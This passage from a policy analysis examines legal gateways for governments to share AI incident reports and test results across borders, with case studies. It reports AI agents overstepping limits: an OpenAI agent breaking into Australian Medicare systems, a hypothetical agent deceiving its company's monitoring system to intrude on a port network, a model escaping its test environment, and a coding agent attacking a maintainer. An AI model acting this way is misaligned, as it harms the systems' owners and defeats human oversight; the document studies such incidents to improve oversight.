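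A waiver removes only the developer's own objection. If an AI agent has broken into another company, that company would have to sign a separate waiver to release its secrets. A waiver also cannot override a government's decision to classify a test result, or a confidentiality rule in an AI statute that has no exception for consent.

### When a developer would sign

Testing the same model twice takes up a developer's time in the busy weeks before a release. If the institutes could see each other's results, one could test whether the model helps with biological weapons while the other tested whether it helps with cyberattacks, and the developer's engineers would answer each question once. Small developers would gain the most because they have fewer people to spare. Matching results from two governments might also reassure a hospital or bank considering buying the model.

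AI developers have less reason to consent than merging firms do, though. A firm usually cannot close a deal until the main authorities have cleared it, but neither institute can stop a developer releasing a model. For consent to save a developer time, the institutes would have to promise to rely on each other's tests and to finish by an agreed date.

A developer has good reason to refuse consent after an embarrassing incident that outsiders don't know about. Neither institute can fine it, but the EU's AI Office can, and a leaked report would help a plaintiff anywhere. A firm that has confessed to taking part in a cartel has a similar worry about who else will read its confession. Secrecy matters less once an incident is public. OpenAI, for example, let METR investigate the Hugging Face breach after disclosing it.

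If developers decided case by case whether to consent, the institutes would exchange many reassuring test results and few reports of near misses. The best time to ask for a standing waiver is therefore before anything has gone wrong, when the developer doesn't yet know what it might want to hide. A government could also offer something in return, such as a safe harbour from penalties or an advantage in bidding for public contracts.

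But pressure to consent has limits where testing is voluntary. A developer that regrets consenting can give the testers less or withhold its next model, leaving the institutes with less to share than before. Consent suits planned tests of a model the developer wants to sell. For an incident the developer would rather keep quiet, the home authority needs both a law requiring the developer to report it and a legal gateway for passing the report on.

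## The legal permissions that AI information would need

Legislators wrote most of the present AI laws with recipients at home in mind, so the legal gateway for sending a report abroad is often missing or unclear. An official who wants to send a file abroad has five questions to answer, in this order:

1. May the agency disclose this information to anyone?
2. May it disclose it to a foreign body, and does this particular body qualify?
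3. What may the recipient use it for?
4. If a journalist or a plaintiff asks the recipient for the file under a public-records law, can the recipient refuse?
5. May the recipient pass it on, and to whom?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the agency cannot share the file. When the law has no rule on the third and fifth questions, agencies can settle them in an MoU. An MoU cannot settle the fourth, because an agency's promise to keep a file secret does not bind a court applying a records law.

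### What the laws now allow

The European Union has the most complete rules. Under Article 78 of the EU AI Act, the Commission and national authorities must protect the trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The article's fifth paragraph lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information, where necessary, with "regulatory authorities of third countries". The two sides must first negotiate a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection, and the exchange must also comply with the EU's trade and other international agreements.

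California's law is narrower. According to the text on CounselStack, an online legal database, the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but the list includes no foreign body. Before sending anything, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The law does not include large developers' summaries of the risks of using their own models internally among the documents officials may send.

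The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, has looser wording. It lets the state's new AI office send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, but does not define that phrase. A lawyer could argue that it covers a foreign ministry, and a developer could reply that a state legislature would have mentioned foreign governments if it had meant to include them.

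The American, British and Australian institutes have no disclosure rules as specific as these. CAISI, the US federal institute, tests models under agreements with developers, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so its agreements and the ordinary law of confidence determine what it may disclose. Australia's institute, announced in November 2025, is in the industry department. Australian public servants may disclose information the government received in confidence only in the course of their duties or with authorisation from someone such as their agency head.

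| Holder | Disclosure at all | To a foreign body | Permitted uses | Records requests for a file from abroad | Onward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes, under a duty of confidentiality | Regulatory authorities covered by a confidentiality arrangement | The authorities' tasks; no rule against use in penalties | Exceptions for commercial interests and international relations | Must consult a national authority in the EU that supplied the file; no rule for foreign senders |
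| California | Incident reports, to listed recipients | None listed | No rule | Exemption covers reports made under the statute; no rule for foreign files | No rule |
| New York (from January 2027) | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | "Other governmental entities"; no rule on foreign ones | No rule | As in California | Reports stay exempt from New York's records law; otherwise no rule |
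| US institute (CAISSI) | Where the law and its agreements allow | No rule | Left to agreements | Exemptions for commercial secrets and classified material; no general one for foreign files | Left to agreements and classification |
| UK AI Security Institute | Where its agreements and the law of confidence allow | No rule | Left to agreements | Exemption for confidential information from another state, subject to a public-interest test | Left to agreements |
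| Australian institute | In the course of duties, or with authority | No rule | No rule | Exemption for information a foreign government sent in confidence | No rule |

The agency that holds the reports may also change. California and New York may each designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to their own, and a developer can then comply by reporting to the federal government. New York would still get a copy of each report, but California's statute does not require one, so a foreign agency that had negotiated access to California's files could lose access to new reports.

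### A report filed in California

Suppose that in March 2027 a Californian developer discovers that one of its agents deceived the company's monitoring system and spent a week inside the network of a Dutch port. The developer files a report with California's Office of Emergency Services. Because the port kept working, the company's lawyers conclude that it does not have to report the incident to the EU. The EU's AI Office then reads about the intrusion in a newspaper and asks the California office for the report.

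The request passes the first question, because California may disclose the report, but fails the second. The statute doesn't expressly ban sending a report abroad, but it lists permitted recipients, and a court would probably read that list as excluding everyone else. Few officials would want to risk unlawfully disclosing a developer's trade secrets.

The AI Office has several ways round this:

- California can send the report to the federal government, and the state's law puts no limit on what a federal office does next. But the federal office has its own secrecy laws, and other departments may want a say.
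- The developer can send Brussels a copy, because the statute does not bind the company to secrecy. Sacramento could simply ask it to.
- The AI Office can demand the information from the developer under its own powers.
- It can try New York, where the developer would probably have had to file a report on the same incident.

The third is the most reliable, and it means the AI Office would need only a tip from California. If the office knows which developer to question and roughly when the incident happened, it can obtain a much fuller account than California holds, since a Californian report need contain little more than a short description. California's statute regulates the sending of reports and has no rule on an official telephoning the AI Office to suggest that it ask a certain company about an incident in a particular month. A cautious official would still want legal advice before calling,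 and a small country without the AI Office's powers could do little with the tip.

If California added the AI Office to its list, nothing in the state's law would stop the Commission from using the report to fine the developer. In Brussels, Article 78 would protect the company's secrets. The EU's law on public access to documents also has exceptions for commercial interests and international relations, although an overriding public interest can defeat the commercial exception. The duty to consult the authority that supplied a file applies only to national authorities inside the EU, so California would have to ask for consultation in an MoU.

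That MoU would need careful wording, because the US Constitution forbids states from making agreements with foreign powers without the consent of Congress. California has nonetheless signed many non-binding memoranda with foreign governments on climate policy, and an AI memorandum could take the same form.

### From Brussels to the United States

After the Hugging Face breach, the AI Office in Brussels held the useful file because OpenAI had notified it. Article 78 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission share such a file with a foreign regulatory authority, but it is hard to find a US office that qualifies as one.

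California's Office of Emergency Services receives mandatory reports and can issue some regulations, so it has a fair claim to be a regulatory authority. CAISI has a weak claim because it tests models by agreement, and a defence undersecretary's office has almost none. The UK's AI Security Institute also has a weak claim. According to *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the AI Office supervises the application of rules and investigates possible infringements, while the British institute does neither. A strict reading of Article 78 would therefore exclude the foreign institutes with the most experience of testing models.

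Even California might fail the requirement of adequate confidentiality. Its public-records exemption covers reports that developers, their employees and members of the public submit under the state's own AI law. A file from the European Commission falls outside that exemption, so the state would have to rely on the general exemptions in its records law to withhold it. New York's exemption has a similar gap. Both legislatures could close the gap by adding a sentence that protects information a foreign authority sends in confidence, as Australia's freedom of information law already does.

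The Commission does not need the gateway for a warning that contains nothing confidential. It could tell every partner that a model under test had escaped through a flaw in its test environment, without describing the flaw or disclosing the model's instructions. Article 78 also does not affect existing rights and duties to issue warnings.

### Institutes that test by agreement

In May 2026 the AI Office had spoken with Anthropic but had no access to its Mythos model, whose skill at finding software flaws was causing alarm in Europe. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, quotes a Commission spokesperson who promised to secure access "if needed" once the office's enforcement powers began in August. The British institute had no such powers, current or pending. Yet according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026),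 the company spent weeks testing the safeguards on Fable, a related model, with the UK and US governments before launching it.

Agreements can thus give an institute early access to a developer's models, but they leave it with little to share with a foreign partner. A regulator's power to demand information and its permission to share it usually come from the same statute, whereas an institute depends on the developer for both access and permission. When a partner asks about a model, the institute cannot obtain one that the developer never submitted, and it may have promised to keep its results on a submitted model confidential. The institute's own scientists produced those results, but the results describe a secret product that the developer supplied on conditions.

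US federal practice points the same way. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, before CAISI was renamed CAISSI. By then, the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and evaluators from across the government may take part. The announcement describes information-sharing with developers and within the US government, but mentions no foreign partner. One stated aim is to understand "the state of international AI competition", so a foreign institute has reason to question what its role would be.

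Thurnherr and colleagues sort possible work between London and Brussels into four levels, from full collaboration to deliberate separation. They suggest the two bodies share testing tools, agree on who evaluates which systems and tell each other about reported incidents. But they would keep separate the evaluations that need sensitive information or special access, along with highly sensitive incidents such as cyberattacks on AI companies. This division is realistic under present law, but it excludes most of what a foreign agency would urgently want to know.

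### Trade secrets and personal data

A trade secret keeps its legal protection only while it stays secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to guard it. A developer that lets a foreign agency see how it trains or monitors a model therefore wants that agency bound in writing to keep the information confidential. American officials also need legal cover, because one who discloses a company's secrets without authority can lose his job and go to prison for up to a year. He will want a statute, a regulation or the developer's written consent before he sends anything.

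Incident reports may also contain personal data. If an AI agent copied patient records in Spain, the evidence could include names and diagnoses, and EU law restricts sending these to a country without equivalent protection. Securities regulators faced the same obstacle, and in 2019 they agreed a standard data-protection arrangement for transfers between European regulators and those elsewhere. AI agencies could copy it. They could usually avoid the problem by removing the names, because an agency trying to stop an attack needs the method and the network addresses more than the patients' identities. But network addresses can also count as personal data in Europe, so some transfers would still need the arrangement.

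### Classification

If the US government classifies a test result, an authorized official must approve its release to a foreign government, and the people who read it need security clearance. Neither the developer's consent nor an MoU can replace that approval. British and Australian intelligence services have long experience of receiving classified American information, but a civilian AI institute with few cleared staff does not. The EU and the United States have had an agreement on protecting classified information since 2007, but it does not require either side to share any.

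More of the relevant information is likely to be classified in future. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments. The executive order of 2 June 2026 required the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. That process also sets the threshold for bringing a model under the order's voluntary testing framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finished the framework in August but had not published it in September. Foreign agencies therefore could not know whether it allowed for sharing results with them.

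Officials can reduce the damage by writing two versions at the start, a classified report with the details and an unclassified page for partners. This is much quicker than asking for declassification during an emergency.

### Export controls and the withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order came after an American company warned officials that researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic replied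 that the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos again but reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). It lifted the controls entirely at the end of the month, after Anthropic added safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*).

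The legal basis was doubtful. The department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners everywhere. It had also advised industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model's weights or code, so the developer has not released the underlying technology. The department's best reply is that rivals can ask a model millions of questions and train a copy on the answers. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but the government withdrew the order within three weeks, and the legal questions remain largely open.

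Such controls probably would not stop one government from telling another what a model can do. The June order named the models and did not mention evaluation findings. American export law controls "technology", which the statute defines to include information "necessary for the development, production or use" of an item. A finding that Mythos can discover unknown flaws in hospital software would not help anyone build Mythos, so it seems unlikely to qualify. The controls also generally exclude information that is already public.

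Detailed test results are more likely than summaries to fall under export controls. Harvard Law Review reports a suggestion by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein that a single answer from a model could count as technology under these controls if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. Test records contain many such answers because testers try to elicit them. A transcript in which a model explains how to make a nerve agent might need a licence, whereas a statement that the model gave a correct explanation probably would not. Some information about cyberattacks is easier to share because the American controls on know-how for intrusion software already exclude exchanges that disclose a vulnerability or help respond to an incident.

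Controls on access would still weaken the exchange of findings. Under the June order's terms, the British institute could have heard the results of American tests but would have needed permission to repeat them on the same model. Without it, the institute would have had to take the results on trust. The affair may also make companies slower to share findings, because a report about one weakness led within days to the withdrawal of a product used worldwide. A GovAI study, *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, suggests that American national security concerns may now do more than European regulation to keep frontier models out of Europe.

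### Use limits for AI information

A foreign agency could use a report to protect the public, question the developer, punish it, or help its own AI industry catch up. California's and New York's laws do not distinguish between these uses. Article 78 ties deletion to the purpose for which an authority obtained the data, but it does not list forbidden uses of information sent by foreign partners, so an AI network would have to write its own list.

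Every recipient should be allowed to use a report for protection and questioning, because a report is useful only if someone may act on it. A recipient should be able to warn a hospital, block an intruder and ask other developers whether their models have the same fault. A ban on commercial and intelligence use matters most for capability information. For example, a ministry that received an evaluation and also funded a national AI company would have to keep the evaluation from the officials who handle the funding.

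Using shared information to punish developers is harder to regulate, because the AI Office both protects the public and issues fines. If the terms only forbid its officials to cite a foreign report as evidence, they can still use it to work out which documents to demand from the developer. Europe's competition authorities deal with this by refusing to open their own cases based on another member's leniency file. The same rule would make sense for near misses but would be too generous where people have been hurt. In those cases, the recipient should be free to investigate, provided it builds its case on evidence it has obtained itself.

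### Ways to open a gateway

Only a change in the statute would give California's officials clear authority to share. The legislature could add to the statute's list any foreign public authority that works on AI safety and has agreed in writing to limits on use and onward transfer. This would include institutes that are not regulators. The same amendment could protect incoming files from records requests. Passing the amendment would take at least one legislative session, and the federal government might object to a state exchanging information with the EU on its own.

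A confidentiality arrangement is quicker where the statute already provides for one, as in the EU. The Commission could negotiate with the UK once both sides agreed which British body counted as a regulatory authority. They could settle this by pairing the institute with a regulator, much as IOSCO lets an applicant rely on another public body's powers. An arrangement cannot help where the sender has no legal gateway for sharing information. California has none, so the AI Office would receive no reports from it even if the two signed an arrangement.

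A developer's consent, like a merger waiver, waives only the developer's own objections and cannot replace an export licence. The easiest way for an institute to get this consent is to add a clause on foreign partners when it renews an agreement. NIST had renegotiated its earlier agreements by May 2026, so the terms can be reopened.

Anonymised summaries need the least legal permission. California must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January 2027. New York's reports begin a year later. These reports could show a foreign agency which failures are becoming more common, but an incident from March 2027 would not appear until January 2028. There are so few frontier developers that a description detailed enough to be useful may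 identify the company anyway. A short warning notice would suit urgent cases better, but it has to name the model, so it needs firmer legal authority.

A foreign institute could also send its test questions to the home institute instead of asking for the file of evaluation results. The home institute would run the questions on the model and return only the scores. CAISI has begun research in this direction with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for computing on data that stays private. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* describes the aim as measuring AI systems while the data, the models or the benchmarks remain confidential. The British could then check an American result without receiving the model or revealing their test questions. The method would not help with an incident, where the recipient needs to know what happened.

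### How wide the gateway should be

Developers have good reasons to want narrow gateways. Each new recipient gives thieves another place to steal a file, and the developer cannot inspect the recipient's security or easily sue it if something goes wrong. A report written for an engineer in California may reach an official in a country that is building a competing model or wants to fine American companies. Developers may then tell their home government less too. Companies can also keep products out of a market. The GovAI study of 375 model releases found that companies had delayed or withheld 11 per cent of them in the EU, compared with the United States. It attributed most delays to regulation, chiefly data protection law, and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, though its data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

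Regulators can answer that people outside the developer's home country already bear the risk. Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders, and it would be difficult to justify to a hospital in Madrid why only the company and California's government should have the details. A legal gateway can also strengthen secrecy because, unlike a leak to a newspaper, it comes with duties and penalties. An analysis on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls the choice between transparency and secrecy a false one. It argues that Article 78 in practice favours companies' secrets over scrutiny, and proposes giving regulators access on confidential but enforceable terms.

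The developers' argument is strongest for detailed evaluation results, because a leak could help an attacker and a partner can often manage with a summary. The argument is weak for a short notice that a named model has broken into outside systems. Such a notice reveals few secrets, and the developer mainly loses the chance to decide when its customers' governments find out.

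## How AI information crosses borders today and how trust is built

Governments already exchange a lot of information about AI, but most of it is advice on how to test models, which they can share without a legal gateway. Incident reports and confidential test results mostly reach a government only when a developer decides to share them, and in 2026 developers sometimes did so months late.

### What the members of NAAIMES exchange

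NAAIMES has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They set it up in November 2024 and renamed it after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), a British government press release, attributes the new name to the members' focus on the science of measuring AI. The UK became Network Coordinator at the same time, which lets British officials shape the agenda and lead the drafting of guidance, but the press release mentions no authority over the other nine members.

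The new name drops the word "safety". Officials who disagree about how far to regulate AI can still agree on how to measure it, which may help explain why the United States has stayed in.

In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a summary of the San Diego talks, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed that evaluators should state what a test is for, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, check transcripts for errors and report how uncertain their results are. They had not settled how flexible a standard report form should be, or how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it. They also left open what information evaluators should share and what they should withhold. Securities regulators settled that question in their memorandum before exchanging evidence under it.

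The network met again in Seoul in 2026, around the time it completed its first guidance document. The guidance is for outside evaluators and covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep logs, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This should make foreign test results easier to interpret.

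In a separate paper on what evaluators should share, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible. It would, however, withhold test data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, along with insights into prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. This guidance helps an institute decide what to publish, but a network also needs rules for information that one agency may show another in confidence.

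### Joint tests

Members have also run tests together. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), a page from Australia's industry department, describes an exercise that tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. The page mentions every NAAIMES member except the United States.

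Singapore announced a joint testing report with Japan at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, a notice from its digital ministry (MDDI). The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) reports that the tests covered ten languages and five categories of harm.

To compare results across languages, testers have to translate each prompt without changing its meaning and agree on what counts as an unsafe answer. A model that refuses to explain how a fraud works in English might explain it in Malay, or give a vague reply that one tester counts as a refusal and another as a failure. Officials who settle hundreds of such cases together learn how carefully their foreign colleagues work and whether they deliver on time.

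A test like this doesn't require a developer's confidential information, because anyone can prompt a public model and compare the replies. Sharing a confidential finding about an unreleased model is much harder, for the legal reasons already described. The published accounts of NAAIMES describe exchanges of methods and best practice but mention no channel for confidential findings or incident reports. Any members that exchange these privately presumably do so under their own arrangements.

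### Who got access to Mythos first

Anthropic's Mythos models are so good at finding software flaws that any government has reason to want early access to protect its hospitals and banks. The American and British governments tested the safeguards on Fable, a related model, before its launch. The EU's AI Office still had no access to Mythos in May 2026. OpenAI, by contrast, had agreed to give the European Commission access to one of its new models. The EU, the UK and the United States all belonged to NAAIMES, but membership did not give them equal access.

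Anthropic has understandable reasons to limit early access, and the American and British institutes have the most testing experience. But limiting access this way means that a developer's convenience largely determines which countries can prepare.

Access can also disappear, as it did in June under the American export controls. AISI later had no pre-release access to Mythos 5.1, so it could not share its own findings with partners before the model came out.

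Warnings about a model like Mythos could also travel through the Financial Stability Board. The Board brings together the authorities that oversee the world's largest banks and can press them to fix weak software. A developer that briefed the Board could reach many of these authorities at once, and they are used to handling confidential information about firms. But the Board deals only with finance, so it would have had little reason to warn the agency that runs Australia's Medicare.

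### The Medicare breach by date

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government website that provides Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health body, then took public and non-public data from the Medicare site. It reached four government systems in all, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

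| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Days since breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent breaks into the Medicare site |
| 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally by this date |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | 84 | Staff find the email during a daily check |
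| 15 September | 88 | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency |
| 19 September | 92 | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| 22 September | 95 | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | 97 | The public learns of the breach from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese |

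Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, the date in California at the time (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). He told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026).

The known harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or passwords, and Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). But the flaw was still there when the agency checked in September, so anyone else who found it in those three months could have used it.

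OpenAI noticed the breach only when it reviewed earlier training and testing runs after the Hugging Face incident in July. It then delayed its notice because it wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI later conceded it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

A regulator network could have done little in the first 54 days, because OpenAI had apparently not yet noticed the breach. OpenAI then knew about it for 29 days before Australia did. A trusted American partner could have warned Australia during that time, but only if OpenAI had told that partner, and no American law clearly required OpenAI to report a break-in that had injured nobody.

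The final nine days of delay occurred inside the Australian government. OpenAI's warning went to a public inbox and took that long to reach the country's own AI institute, even though Australia belonged to NAAIMES. A network could easily have prevented this by giving developers the phone number of a staffed desk in each member country.

Australia has since decided to legislate. It plans a dedicated AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), and will make reporting of AI breaches mandatory, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the government wants "significant penalties". The legislation, due in 2027, could lead developers to notify Australia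 sooner after they discover a breach, but other countries would benefit only if Australia passed the reports on.

Because developers hold the information about AI-driven attacks, other governments have also pressed them to report it faster. At a closed-door meeting during a cybersecurity conference in Singapore in October, countries asked Anthropic and OpenAI for more transparency and quicker notice of such attacks, according to Ng (2026), in *Singapore International Cyber Week*.

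### What leaders promised in autumn 2026

Norway and Finland launched a joint call on 21 September, shortly before Albanese revealed the Medicare breach. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies for mandatory testing before release. It asks governments for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents", but doesn't specify who would report what to whom. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification.

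Leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed the call at launch, and it remained open to others. By late October the number of countries had grown to 22, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). The launch list did not include the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan or South Korea.

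Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a more practical step, a voluntary pilot, at an online meeting of the call's supporters on 28 October. Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and the details to record. They would then look for secure ways to collect and exchange the reports, and decide later whether to build something larger.

The pilot would cover serious failures and near misses that governments, businesses and other users encounter, including cases that the law does not require anyone to report. Wong wants users' accounts because most safety information about frontier models now comes from their developers. Sharing would respect legitimate security and commercial sensitivities, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). After the meeting, Finland and Norway announced expert talks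 among interested countries but set no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

Reports from users would reduce governments' dependence on developers when the user notices a problem. Services Australia did not notice a breach for 84 days and learned of it only from OpenAI's email. The pilot would therefore work best for visible failures, such as an agent that deletes a hospital's files, and worst for intrusions that are hard to detect.

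The Paris declaration followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is the official French publication, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the fuller list of signatory governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

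The signatories say they are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning, but the detailed wording is much weaker. They "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents and of sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents, AI control incidents and other early signs of serious harm. They go no further on a new channel than "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

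The declaration is firmer on test results. Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. This would help small countries that have no testers of their own, but it would leave out sensitive findings, which a network would need a confidential channel to share.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the French group CeSIA says it has no means of enforcement. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions. The European Commission, Australia and Singapore, which had all supported the September call, are also missing from the Dutch government's list of signatories. The signatories therefore do not include the home government of OpenAI and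 Anthropic, the EU office that can question them, or Australia, whose Medicare portal OpenAI's agent had breached.

The Paris declaration's main weakness as a basis for exchange is that it lacks the detailed terms for requests and the entry test in IOSCO's memorandum, and does not name the offices that would exchange reports. CeSIA has a point about the declaration's lack of legal force, but IOSCO's memorandum is not binding either, and regulators use it constantly.

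A smaller agreement followed three days later. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the two governments will explore closer work between AISI and AI Norway, including sharing best practices on testing and knowledge of advanced AI systems' capabilities and risks. The statement creates no rights or obligations, and any exchange is subject to each country's laws. Even so, it names the bodies that would talk to each other and would give Norway, which is outside NAAIMES, a direct link to the network's coordinator.

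### Which incidents should cross a border

Any of these schemes would need a way to decide which incidents to pass on. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria that an official applies in sequence. The result is "escalate" if governments need to coordinate a response, "alert" if they should share information or offer help, and "discard" if no international response is necessary.

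An incident escalates if it meets the third criterion, which covers a few especially dangerous events. It also escalates if the harm reaches level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale and containing it requires international coordination. Less severe incidents can lead to an alert if they matter across borders or reveal a weakness that other systems may share. The table applies the criteria to the Medicare breach.

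| Criterion | Question | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Did AI help cause the incident? | Yes, OpenAI confirmed it |
| 2. Scope | Does an existing exclusion apply, such as one for military systems? | No |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with CBRN weapons, did its weights leave the developer's control, or did the developer lose control of it? | Arguable: the agent broke into systems on its own and OpenAI noticed weeks later |
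| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? | Probably, once OpenAI's Hugging Face breach was known |
| 5. Harm | Has a recognised type of harm occurred, and is it at level 4 or above? | Unauthorised access to data, but well below level 4 on present evidence |
| 6. Spread across borders | Does containing it take international coordination? | Partly: Australia could repair its site, but only OpenAI could restrain the agent |
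| 7. Irreversible harm | Did permanent damage in one country affect others? | No sign of it |
| 8. Near miss | Did it reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries? | Yes: a similar agent could break into another government's site |

The breach deserves at least an alert because it meets the eighth criterion. Whether it should escalate depends on what "loss of developer control" means. If an agent that breaks into a government website on its own initiative counts as out of control, the incident escalates no matter how little harm it did. Gomez and colleagues assigned only an alert to an incident in which a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its work, which suggests a narrower reading. But nobody had identified that agent's operator or model, so the comparison is imperfect.

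For a regulator network, the choice between an alert and escalation matters less than it seems, because an alert would already justify telling Australia and the other members that agents were breaking into government sites. Escalation would add a coordinated response, such as asking OpenAI to suspend similar agents until it had found the cause.

The third criterion borrows from the World Health Organization, whose rules require countries to report any case of smallpox or certain other diseases. An AI network could agree on a similar short list of incidents to always report. The list would be easier to apply than a general test of seriousness, and it would leave a home authority less room to dismiss an embarrassing incident as unimportant.

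Grouping incidents by cause is also useful across borders. One country may see a single agent getting past an access restriction as trivial, but ten similar cases in six countries point to a fault in the model. EU financial rules already require firms to combine related computer failures in this way. At present, the developer is the most likely to see all ten cases. The paper calls this "detection asymmetry" and argues that reporting should be mandatory because the party with the best view of a hazard has the least reason to report it.

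The evidence for the criteria is thin. Gomez and colleagues tried them on ten incidents they had chosen themselves, and acknowledge that other assessors might judge the cases differently. Five incidents were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded. One of the discarded incidents was OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. The framework excludes that case because AI did not cause the attack, although many governments would want to know about it.

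The severity scale also has no way to add harm across categories, according to the paper. The paper says that two cases, involving sexualised deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots, escalated because their combined harm was severe enough, although neither reached level 4 in any single category. An official who applied the written rules strictly might therefore have reached a different result.

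Some harms appear as a pattern across many users rather than as separate incidents. The paper cites OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. That is far too many for individual notices abroad, and waiting for one dramatic case would miss the problem. Gomez and colleagues propose tracking the rate and reporting abnormal changes, much as banks monitor fraud losses. Developers would first have to define the harms in the same way, which they don't yet do.

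### How trust grows

Slaughter expects officials to behave well towards colleagues they will meet again. NAAIMES members already meet repeatedly, and between meetings they write guidance and run tests together. This work shows them which colleagues are competent and reliable, but not which can keep a secret, because little of the material they share is secret.

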